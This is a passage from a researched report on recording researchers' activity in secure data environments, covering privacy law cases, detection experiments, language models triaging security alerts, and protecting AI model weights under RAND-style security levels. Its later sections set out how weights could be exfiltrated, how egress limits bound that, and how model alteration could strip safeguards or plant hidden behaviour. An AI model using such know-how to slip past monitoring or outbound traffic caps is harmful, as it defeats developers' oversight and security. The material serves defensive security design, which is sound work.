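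Researchers also fear that managers will use the logs to judge how hard they work. Login times look like a timesheet, but the logs don't show a day spent reading papers. A data provider could respond by promising to use the records only for security, but the Australian Bureau of Statistics does not promise this in its privacy notice for DataLab. The notice allows the Bureau to use recordings for "assessment", without explaining what might be assessed, and to use researchers' personal information in analysis that supports new products and services. The Bureau probably has no interest in anyone's productivity, but researchers can't be sure of this from the notice.

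The objection with the most developed theory is that recording treats researchers as suspects after they have been vetted. Desai and Ritchie (2010), in *Effective Researcher Management*, criticised data providers for viewing users as a risk and argued for training them and encouraging them to cooperate. Ritchie and Welpton, in *Addressing the human factor in data access* (2014), extended the argument, starting from the standard economic model, in which a data owner cannot fully control what a researcher does. If the owner assumes that researchers will follow only the rules it can check, the rational policy is to watch them, threaten penalties and withhold information about how much it can see.

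Ritchie and Welpton thought this policy was based on a mistaken view of people. They cited research on policing which suggests that people obey rules more readily when they think the rules and their enforcement are fair. They also relied on peer pressure. In the training for SecureLab, staff warned researchers that one person's misuse could lead to hundreds of others losing access. SecureLab then had some 600 researchers and few staff. Ritchie and Welpton thought it impossible to monitor every researcher directly, so they wanted the community to police itself.

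They called their evidence from SecureLab "anecdotal", and they did not compare monitored researchers with similar unmonitored ones. A service can also train people well and still keep a log. Colleagues can report only what they notice, and few people work beside someone who is logged in at home.

The UK Biobank case gives services a stronger reply, because vetting can't stop someone who gets in through a colleague's account. Recording also serves the people whose data is held, who have no say in which researchers a service approves. Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and the Goldacre Review*, argued that secure environments reduce patients' need to trust anyone, because trusting means accepting the risk of betrayal. Affleck, Westaway and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted research environments are definitely about trust*, called this "fundamentally mistaken", since these environments remove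 only some of the risks. On either view, patients have good reason to want more than a researcher's word, which justifies keeping some record of what researchers do, though not necessarily a video of their sessions.

### Necessity, proportionality and notice

European courts and regulators have dealt with many of the same objections in disputes between employers and staff. They broadly ask whether the monitoring is necessary for a legitimate purpose, whether the intrusion is proportionate to that purpose, and whether staff knew about it beforehand.

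The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in September 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week and produced a 45-page transcript, which included exchanges with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but the Grand Chamber ruled by 11 votes to 6 that they had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence.

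The court listed the points that national courts should examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring, and of its nature, in advance;
- how far it went, including whether it covered only the flow of messages or their content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
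- what happened to the employee as a result;
- what safeguards there were, especially against reading content without prior notice.

Bărbulescu knew that personal use was forbidden, but his employer had not told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be or that it might read the contents of his messages. A service that forbids misuse and says only that it "may monitor" its users leaves out the same information.

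A July 2017 ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court shows that telling staff about monitoring is not enough to make it lawful. A company had told its staff that it would log their use of its systems, then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. It confronted a web developer with the results and dismissed him after he admitted to some private work. The court refused to let the company use the keylogger data and found the dismissal invalid. The company had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it began recording, and the developer's failure to object did not amount to consent. The court was also concerned that such software collects passwords and card numbers that the employer doesn't need. However, it accepted that an employer may, without suspicion, temporarily store staff's browser histories and check samples of them. The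 distinction between these two kinds of monitoring is close to the one between an event log and a recording of content.

Under the UK regulator's October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, similar tests apply before anyone complains. Employers should define their purpose, choose the least intrusive way of achieving it and tell workers what they collect and why. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, employers must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The regulator gives keystroke monitoring as an example of such high-risk monitoring. It also warns that people expect more privacy at home than in the workplace.

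In December 2024, the French regulator fined a property company €40,000, partly over software on the computers of staff who worked from home. The software took regular screenshots and counted someone as inactive after a set period of 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement. The company could deduct unexplained inactivity from pay. The regulator considered keyboard and mouse activity a poor measure of work, because meetings and phone calls don't involve typing. It also found that the screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. The company had not given staff adequate written information or carried out an impact assessment. Several managers also shared one administrator account, so no one could trace who had looked at the data.

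Regulators continued to punish this kind of monitoring in 2026. In April they fined a company €71,474 for secretly monitoring everything employees did on their work computers (Holzhofer, 2026, *71.474 Euro Bußgeld gegen RIEDL PRECISION*). In July they fined an employee €4,000 for unlawfully monitoring staff with spy software (Holzhofer, 2026, *4.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Angestellter*). An administrator who watches colleagues without authority may therefore be fined personally.

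The largest of the 2026 fines involved location data. Robinson (2026), in *Italy fines Sicuritalia 2.06 million euros over guard tracking*, reports that a security company logged the position of its guards' devices every two minutes from July 2017 to June 2026. For years it did this without the labour authorisation that Italian law requires, and the Italian regulator fined it €2,055,000 in November. The company needed approval even though a security company plausibly needs to know where its guards are.

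### When the recorder is not the employer

In most of these cases the employer did the recording, but a researcher in a secure data environment usually works for a university, while a statistical agency or another institution runs the service that records her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart cover any organisation that decides how to use personal data, so the service must still have a lawful reason for recording, collect no more data than it needs and explain what it does. If the service is a public body, such as the Office for National Statistics, the right to private life binds it directly. Services in Australia and the United States are subject to other laws, and the European cases are at most a guide to them.

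Employment law may not apply to a data service that does not employ the researcher. The Italian requirement for labour authorisation, for example, applies to employers. A researcher may have less collective protection against a data service than against her own university, because no union or staff council negotiates with the service on her behalf.

Consent is a weak legal basis for session recording. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a researcher whose project depends on one dataset can't easily refuse. Her signature on the terms of use shows little more than that she received notice. A service would do better to rely on its public task or its legitimate interest in protecting the data. From March 2029, operators covered by Article 73 of the European Health Data Space Regulation will also have a legal duty to keep logs, which will give them a basis for event logging but probably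 not for screen recording.

A data service has a stronger case on proportionality than the employers in these cases, because it is protecting other people's medical or tax records rather than checking for idleness, and its recordings contain far less of the researcher's private life. However, the penalties she could face are serious.

The necessity of video recording is harder to show. Event logs and output checks already cover most ways of taking data out in bulk, so the main reason for video is to catch people who browse individual records by hand. If nobody reviews the video, the service can justify it only as a deterrent or as evidence for later investigations, and a court might ask why the service needs to record every session of every researcher.

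The tests for employers apply to the university if it receives the records and uses them for a purpose of its own. For example, a data service might send a department its researchers' login times after a suspected breach, and the head of department might then use them in an appraisal. The simplest protection is a contract that lets the service share only the records relevant to a breach and forbids the university to use them for anything else.

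Researchers can also ask to see the data held about them. In October 2026 the Italian regulator fined a company €25,500 in a case about employees' right of access and company email accounts, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines a company EUR 25 500 over employee access rights*. A data service would struggle to hand over a screen recording, because the recording also shows patients' records. The service could instead let the researcher watch it inside the secure environment, or provide the event log with other people's details removed.

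This right may become weaker because the European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* ("Misuse of data at work could soon become harder to uncover"; Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken employees' data protection rights.

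### Designs that record less

A service can meet many of the objections by recording events first and content only where events are not enough. Kavianpour and colleagues recommend a log of events: login attempts, the tools a researcher used and for how long, the processes that ran, and the names and sizes of imported and exported files. Such a log would contain no mistyped passwords and few unpublished ideas, though it would still show when someone was working. The service could also replace researchers' names with codes until reviewers found something to follow up, which would make the log less useful for judging performance.

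A service could leave keystroke logging off unless a data owner asks for it, as SURE does in Australia. The German judgment suggests further conditions, such as a written reason, a named project and an end date. The service should also tell researchers before logging starts. A dishonest researcher might then change her behaviour, but a service with a concrete suspicion can suspend her access immediately instead of collecting evidence in secret.

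The table shows one way of combining these measures. The periods are only examples.

| Record | When it runs | How long the service keeps it | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, file openings, queries and exports | Every session | Two years | Trained reviewers, who see codes instead of names |
| Commands and saved code | Every session | Until the project ends, plus one year | Reviewers checking the project's purpose |
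| Keystrokes | Named projects, on a data owner's written request | 30 days | Two people must approve |
| Screen video | Projects with the most sensitive data | 30 days, unless an investigation needs it | Two people must approve |

Deleting recordings sooner protects both patients and researchers, because it limits what a thief or a curious member of staff could find. A service that recorded 15,000 hours of video a week, as in the earlier calculation, would hold about 64,000 hours at any time if it deleted recordings after 30 days, and 780,000 hours if it kept them for a year.

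If video is deleted after a short period, it will often be gone when someone needs it. UK Biobank's review of logs went back almost two years, so thirty days of video would have been of little use unless the exports were very recent. Event logs are cheaper and less intrusive to keep, which makes them the better record for investigations that start late. When a session triggers an alert, the service can automatically keep its video for longer.

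Requiring a second person's approval before anyone can play a recording would keep administrators from watching out of curiosity. Suppose the file log shows that an analyst opened a table of 5,000 patients and then ran no commands for an hour. A reviewer would first ask her what she was doing. If her answer didn't settle the matter, the reviewer would request the video of that hour and give a reason, and a data protection officer outside the review team would approve or refuse the request. If the officer approved, the software would release only that hour and log who watched it. The service would then tell the analyst that someone had watched her session and why, unless telling her would harm an investigation.

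The American catalogue of security controls includes a similar safeguard, which requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records, but not viewing them. A service can enforce joint approval for viewing by encrypting each recording and splitting the key so that neither person can open the file alone. Two colleagues who approve each other's requests without reading them would defeat the purpose, so the second approver should have no stake in the investigation. Waiting for approval need not leave the data exposed, because staff can suspend the analyst's account immediately and watch the recording later.

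## Experiments on spotting misuse in activity logs

A reviewer who must justify opening a recording needs a reason to choose that session. Software can provide one by searching the event logs for unusual behaviour. Researchers have tested such software mainly on simulated company logs and hospital records, and none of the experiments below used logs from a secure data environment.

Three measures recur in these experiments. The detection rate is the share of misuse that the software flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent activity that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged activity that is misuse.

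### Simulated culprits in company logs

Real logs rarely come with a list of everyone who misbehaved, so many studies use the CERT insider-threat datasets, which simulate the logins, emails, file use and web browsing of an invented company. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes release r4.2, which contains 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees from January 2010 to June 2011. Experts planted 7,316 malicious activities, about one in every 4,500, in the records of 70 employees (7% of the staff).

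*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several methods on this release. Software that learned each person's habits and flagged any departure from them detected 89% of the planted misuse, with 291 false alarms a day. A method that raised an alarm only after several weak signals about the same person detected 46–47%, with 1.5 to 5.4 false alarms a day. A small team could check five alarms a day but not 291, so in practice it would have to accept missing more than half of the misuse.

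*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on the same data. Simple thresholds produced 79.72 false alarms a day, and requiring more kinds of evidence cut this to 6.32. The stricter method had an F1 score of 0.675 for identifying culprits. F1 combines the detection rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, so this score could mean that the software caught about two-thirds of the culprits and that about two-thirds of the people it flagged were culprits. Another method raised only 0.42 false alarms a day, but its F1 was 0.031, so it was almost useless.

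The culprits in the CERT data may also be unusually easy to catch. Flynt (2026) notes in *OrgForge-IT* that the data lack several common kinds of misuse. He cites a comparison in which existing methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on a newer simulated dataset.

Canale's software did much worse on real logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and 1.05 billion events. A red team, whose job is to imitate attackers, was active on the network during that time. The software flagged new behaviour 32,000 times a day, because people constantly log in to machines they haven't used before. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, it found the red team in only one alert, which covered 19 of 169 cases. The software had only login records, which made the test hard, and a red team behaves more like an intruder than an approved researcher. But research also involves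 a lot of new behaviour, so novelty would probably be a poor warning sign in a secure data environment too.

### Real logs from hospitals

Hospitals are a closer comparison, because their staff have valid accounts and sometimes use them to look up a neighbour or colleague. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for legitimate reasons for opening a record instead of suspicious behaviour. For example, an appointment with a doctor explained why that doctor opened the patient's record. Using appointments, departments and other hospital data, their software could explain over 94% of 4.5 million accesses at the University of Michigan Health System.

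That could still leave up to 270,000 accesses to check in a hospital system that recorded more than 4 million in a single week. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper, since a doctor can open her own patient's record out of curiosity. The method would be harder to use in a secure data environment, because an approved project explains why an analyst opened a table of 5,000 patients but not why she spent a long time on one row.

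Many hospitals use rules to flag risky accesses. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which recorded 48.6 million accesses in 28 working days. Its rules flag an employee who shares a surname, an address or a department with the patient, or who lives nearby. Such rules flag many innocent people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week and found that five simple clinical reasons explained 16–43% of the high-risk ones. The true share is probably higher, because the software didn't check for every good reason.

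Researchers usually can't calculate a detection rate from real hospital logs because nobody knows how much misuse the logs contain. In *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy*, Boddy, Hurst and colleagues (2019) flagged 145 of 1,007,727 entries from a specialist hospital in Liverpool. That number depends on the cut-off score they chose, and they had no record of which accesses were improper. They also wrote that most incidents are discovered because the patient or employee whose privacy was violated notices, much as outsiders alerted UK Biobank.

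Experiments on simulated hospital logs give more precise results, but these are harder to trust. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 on synthetic logs and acknowledges that tests on real logs are rare. The rules in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) caught every planted case with a precision of about 0.85. But 99 of the 500 sessions were planted misuse, or about one in five. That precision implies about 17 false alarms among the 401 innocent sessions, a rate of roughly 4%. If only one session in 10,000 were misuse, the same rules would produce more than 400 false alarms for each real case.

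### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions, one of them malicious, and its software detects 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It will almost certainly flag the malicious session, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The chance that a given alarm is right is

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. People tend to expect something closer to 99%, because they overlook how rare misuse is to begin with. Statisticians call that rarity the base rate.

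The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes software for detecting malicious commands. The software raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they later traced this to the base rate.

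The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and the amount of misuse.

| Malicious sessions in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 5% |
| 126 (the share of bad user-days in CERT r4.2) | 99% | 1% | 99 | 56% |
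| 1,980 (the share in Hoang's simulation) | 99% | 1% | 80 | 96% |

When misuse is this rare, cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold makes an alarm about nine times as likely to be right. Halving the detection rate affects a reviewer's workload much less, but it matters a great deal to the patients whose cases the software misses. The last two rows show why published results look so good. The same software's alarms are right 96% of the time when a fifth of sessions are malicious, and 1% of the time when one in 10,000 is.

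*RedChronos* (2025), which uses a language model to read the CERT logs, reports an accuracy of 97.9% and describes its false-alarm rate of 2.2% as "extremely low". At that rate, 10,000 innocent sessions would produce 220 false alarms.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still useful. A session it flags is 100 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, which may justify a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but not suspending the researcher. In the earlier staffing calculation, a 1% false-alarm rate left reviewers with 75 innocent sessions to watch each week, which would occupy half a full-time post. At 0.1%, they would have seven or eight, which would take about two hours to watch when played at eight times normal speed.

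The false-alarm rate also matters to researchers. At a rate of 1% per login, someone who logs in 230 times a year has a 90% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²³⁰). At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 21%. These figures assume false alarms are spread randomly among researchers, but those with unusual habits would probably be flagged repeatedly. An analyst who works at night, tries a new method or scrolls through individual records may look more suspicious than a thief who exports one table during office hours.

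Simulated employees rarely explore data in this way, so experiments may underestimate how many false alarms real research would cause. When Canale added a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday to a simulated company, false alarms rose only from 30 to 35 a day, but a programmer can anticipate these events more easily than an analyst's hunches.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read an alert and the log entries behind it, then decide whether a person needs to see the alert. Canale tested this with two of Google's models in a simulated company of 200 people that faced both outside attackers and dishonest staff. Ordinary detection software raised the alerts, and the model could dismiss those it judged innocent.

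| Who reviewed the alerts | Attacks still flagged | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 53% | 32.7 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| The same model, with limits on what it could dismiss | 38% | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is close to the tenfold cut in the base-rate table. But they also dismissed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks the software had caught. An operator that measured only the drop in alarms to check would overrate the models.

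Canale got better results by improving the detection software and sending the riskiest alerts straight to people. With Gemini 4 reviewing the rest, the system flagged 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision in the first three simulations, but it missed 4 of 23 in three new ones. The system relied heavily on rules written for known attacks, detecting 88% of the types those rules covered and 17% of the others. Attacks were extremely common in the simulations, at about 49 a day among 200 people, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct at a real company.

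Flynt's benchmark covers misuse by staff more directly. Ten language models read 2,904 records from 51 simulated days at a company with three culprits. The main scores cover two, a disgruntled employee and a malicious one, and all ten models caught both. On records from before any misuse began, most models wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. The third culprit had carelessly posted a password. The main test required two suspicious signals before investigating anyone, so it would always miss a person who made a single serious mistake.

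In the most relevant case, the malicious insider phoned an employee called Chris and then logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight then treated Chris as a suspect. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, because he was working normally on his own devices that day. A similar mistake in a secure data environment could lead an operator to accuse a researcher whose login someone had stolen. The benchmark has only three simulated culprits, so it can reveal a weakness like this but can't measure how common it is. Newer models may do better.

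### Software that watches the screen

Software that interprets screen recordings could check the video that operators don't have the staff to watch. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) describes a system that takes an image every five seconds while someone works in Excel. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, then lists the person's actions, such as applying a filter or editing a formula. The system was designed to suggest better ways of working, so its results don't show that it could recognise misuse. It would also miss many rows that an analyst scrolled past quickly between images.

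*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to surveillance. University teachers used a vision-language model to check recordings that students had made of themselves during assessments. The model marked when a student moved off camera or kept looking away, and the teachers watched only those clips. This cut the checking time for a recording from about an hour to a minute. The clips might show cheating, or just natural movement or bad lighting. The time saved also doesn't show how accurate the checks were, because the teachers couldn't notice cheating in the parts they didn't watch.

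Cheap review of this kind would remove much of the work of watching recordings. Taking one image every five seconds from the 15,000 hours of weekly video in the staffing calculation would produce 10.8 million images. If a model could check each image for $0.0008, the lowest price per alert in Canale's tests, the total would be about $8,600 a week, compared with the wages of 50 full-time reviewers. This is a rough estimate because Canale's models read short text alerts rather than screenshots.

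A secure data environment also couldn't normally send patients' records to an outside company's model, so it would have to run one on its own computers. This need not be expensive for text logs. Canale estimated that reserving a suitable processor for a small local model cost about $190 for two days, or about $35,000 a year. One version of that model missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, but it let through 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

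People would still have to investigate what the software flags by reading the project's approval, asking the researcher what she was doing and judging whether her answer is plausible. A model can do some of this if it has the right documents. In Canale's tests, the small model's detection rate fell from 30% to 21% without the tables that linked people to their accounts and devices. In a secure data environment, a model would also need each project's approved purpose, and even then it would have no record of a colleague asking the analyst that morning to check a strange value.

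Review that takes little staff time would also weaken the accidental protection researchers get from nobody having time to watch most recordings. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes software that takes a screenshot whenever someone types or clicks, has a model turn it into text, and builds a general profile of the person. A service that did the same could search years of work for the private details that researchers fear a recording might reveal. The service could limit the harm by having the model report only possible breaches and deleting the rest, as the astronomy teachers deleted the original recordings after extracting the clips.

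### Whether people behave better when watched

Recording might be worthwhile even with poor detection if it discouraged misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports the most encouraging experiment, which took place at a large American academic medical centre in 2018. A monitoring system had caught 444 employees opening patients' records without permission. The hospital chose 219 of them at random and emailed them the same night to say that it had noticed and that such access was a privacy violation. Over the following months, 4 of them (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email.

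This is strong evidence for prompt personal warnings, but not for logging alone. The hospital monitored both groups, yet 40% of those who received no warning went on to commit a total of 326 further violations, nearly all involving the same patient as before. An operator that records everything but never responds may also see misuse continue.

This result calls for some caution because Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring to hospitals. The article is also carelessly written. It calls the trial "nonrandomized" despite the random selection, and its methods section describes a statistical test of Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. But the difference between 2% and 40% is too large for these flaws to explain easily.

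Other experiments tested what happens when people know they are being monitored, with much less favourable results. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the quality of some students' work. The checks improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, and they made the students less punctual. About 10% of participants stole coins, and monitoring did not change that rate. Because the researchers monitored work quality rather than theft, the result mainly suggests that monitoring one kind of behaviour may not improve another. Similarly, a researcher who knows that the service logs her exports may be no less likely to photograph the screen.

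For *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2021) hired remote gig workers to do a task in which misconduct was observable. Workers behaved better after reading about the employer's social responsibility or its code of ethics. Telling them they were being monitored largely cancelled this benefit. The result supports Ritchie and Welpton's concern that treating researchers as suspects can make them less willing to cooperate.

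*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), an article in Harvard Business Review, reports two studies in which monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for example by cheating on a test. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they know someone is watching. According to a summary by Advisory Board (2022), the effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated, which the researchers tested partly by varying how respectfully an administrator spoke to them.

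*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on staff who felt more heavily monitored. The survey measured what staff said they intended to do, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Approved researchers have much more to lose than gig workers and students, since a breach can end their access to data and perhaps their career. They may therefore respond more strongly to monitoring, but they may also need it less. The hospital trial suggests a cheap approach that an operator could test. When software flags a session, the operator could send the researcher a polite message the same day asking what she was doing. The message would have to avoid accusing her, because 99 out of 100 alarms are likely to be false.

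## How guarding model weights differs from guarding personal data

The services and experiments described so far protect personal data. An AI developer that let outside researchers work remotely on a model would be protecting its weights, and a record of researchers' activity that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for the other.

### What someone could take, and how fast

A diagnosis is short enough that a researcher who sees it on her screen can remember or photograph it, and measuring network traffic will not detect the loss. A full set of model weights is too large to take this way. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, put the size of the leading models in the terabytes. One terabyte of text would fill 200 million screens of 5,000 characters each. RAND estimates that a person can read no more than about 100 bits per second, and at that speed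 a terabyte would take over 2,500 years.

A thief therefore has to move the weights as a file. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The table compares this with personal data, assuming 100 bytes per person.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's record | 100 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |
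| A table of 5,000 patients | 500 kilobytes | 4 milliseconds | 4 seconds |
| A table of 500,000 participants | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| A full set of weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

The two also differ in how harm grows with the size of a leak. A single leaked record can harm the person it describes, so even a small leak of personal data matters. RAND doubted that 1% of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief, but warned that a larger part, such as a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. A developer can therefore let a little data out without giving a thief a usable model.

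Screen video is the more informative record for personal data, because only video shows which rows a researcher looked at. Measured outgoing traffic matters far more for weights, because video of the desktop may not show a file transfer at all, while sending a terabyte over the network always adds a terabyte to the traffic total. Traffic totals also take up almost no storage and avoid most of the objections to session recording. The developer can set a limit on outgoing traffic as well, which works even if nobody reads the log.

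### RAND's security levels and limits on traffic

For a 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels for model weights, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before. Parts of the report are now out of date, but developers and researchers still use the levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the records and limits it requires |
|---|---|---|
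| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | A record of every sensitive interaction, which nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard; automated alerts; manual checks of a sample of traffic |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on all outgoing traffic; hardware protection for the logs |
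| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

At SL3, RAND would let authorised users run any code on the weights if the developer caps the total output, for example at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes a year. RAND's two examples of such a cap differ widely. A server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour would release at most 3.5 gigabytes a year, while a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts would allow 600 gigabytes, far above the 1% limit.

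RAND also advises developers to assume that the weights are at most a tenth of their actual size, because an incomplete or less precise copy might still work well. On that assumption, 50 full quotas would add up to the whole model in two months. A developer would need to cap the total across all accounts as well as the amount for each one.

SL4 extends the limit to every connection and enforces it in hardware, for example with slow cables. RAND suggested a limit of 5% of the weights per year. SL4 also bars third parties from accessing the weights, which would exclude outside researchers even if the developer recorded everything they did.

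RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to that work.

In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) side with the supporters and propose keeping weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data. This limit should prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but this does not mean that either company has endorsed the draft or adopted the limit.

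Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, argue similarly for limiting outgoing data, because the limit caps how much any thief can take. Two of them work at Anthropic, and they cite a 2025 company statement on the subject. They acknowledge that the limit also burdens legitimate users. Compression could reduce that burden for text. When they asked a model to restate its answer briefly and then compressed the result, it shrank to about 3% of its original size.

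A remote desktop fits badly with such limits because the screen images it sends are outgoing traffic. If they used 1 megabit per second, an hour's work would send out 450 megabytes, over 1,000 times RAND's hourly example. A researcher who worked ten hours a week would exceed the annual 10 gigabytes in her third week. The developer could exempt the images but would then depend on the security of the researcher's terminal. A text terminal or a remote job server would use far less of the allowance.

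### Small secrets that behave like personal data

Some of a developer's secrets are small enough to escape these limits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. It notes that some of the most valuable ideas have no natural "size defense". The attention mechanism behind modern language models is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in a casual conversation.

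Like a diagnosis, such an idea can be learned from a single screen. A researcher can read it in the code without causing unusual network traffic. Access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so an outsider invited to study a model may learn design secrets without looking for them. Screen video can establish whether she saw a particular file, but it cannot undo what she learned from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put more emphasis on compartmentalisation, which means showing each person only what she needs. They would restrict remote work on these ideas to approved fixed locations at their second-highest level and ban it at the highest.

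A compact fine-tuning file is another exception. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores the change compactly instead of saving a new copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues explain that it replaces the update to a *d* by *k* table of numbers with the product of two smaller tables, one *d* by *r* and the other *r* by *k*, where *r* is small. If *d* and *k* are both 10,000 and *r* is 16, the full update has 100 million numbers and the compact one has 320,000, or 0.32% as many.

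At the same ratio, the file for a one-terabyte model would be 3.2 gigabytes. That is too much to read off a screen, but it would fit within an annual limit of 10 gigabytes. The best protection is to check outputs, as data services do for tables. The file works only with the model it was made for, so it is most useful when the recipient already has that model or the model is public.

### Why research on weights is hard to log

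Much of the research that needs weights examines how a model works internally, for example how it arrives at an answer. In a proposal for securing outside audits, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish call such work "almost impossible" without gradients, which show how small changes inside a model would affect its output. Researchers often have to write new code for each experiment. RAND noted that popular software for this work failed its SL3 test because it gave users full access to the weights.

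Code that runs on weights is harder to judge than the code that researchers submit to OpenSAFELY. A log may show how long a program ran and which files it opened, but not everything it calculated in memory or what its output contains. A reviewer can look for table cells that describe too few patients, but has no similar check for a file of a million decimal numbers. RAND warned that making code safe requires much more than checking that it doesn't copy the weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that operations the developer has approved individually can still reveal data when combined.

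Thiergart and colleagues would allow only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed to run inside the enclaves. This would also apply to code for research on a model's inner workings. The developer would get a much better record than a video provides, but a researcher with a new idea would have to wait for approval before trying it.

The files that researchers create during their analysis can be as large as the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Saving all these numbers takes 2 megabytes per token. For 375,000 words, about the length of four novels, the file would reach a terabyte. An alert for large new files inside the environment would go off constantly during honest work. Limiting how much data can leave the environment avoids this problem, but the researcher has to finish her analysis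 inside and take out only a summary.

Some projects also need to change the model, for instance to test whether its safety training survives further training. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of different kinds of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body. They consider permission to read a model's internals high-risk for theft, and permission to alter them the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour. A log can show which job changed the weights, but not how the changed model will respond to every future question. A sensible precaution is to give the researcher a separate copy inside the environment and delete it when the project ends.

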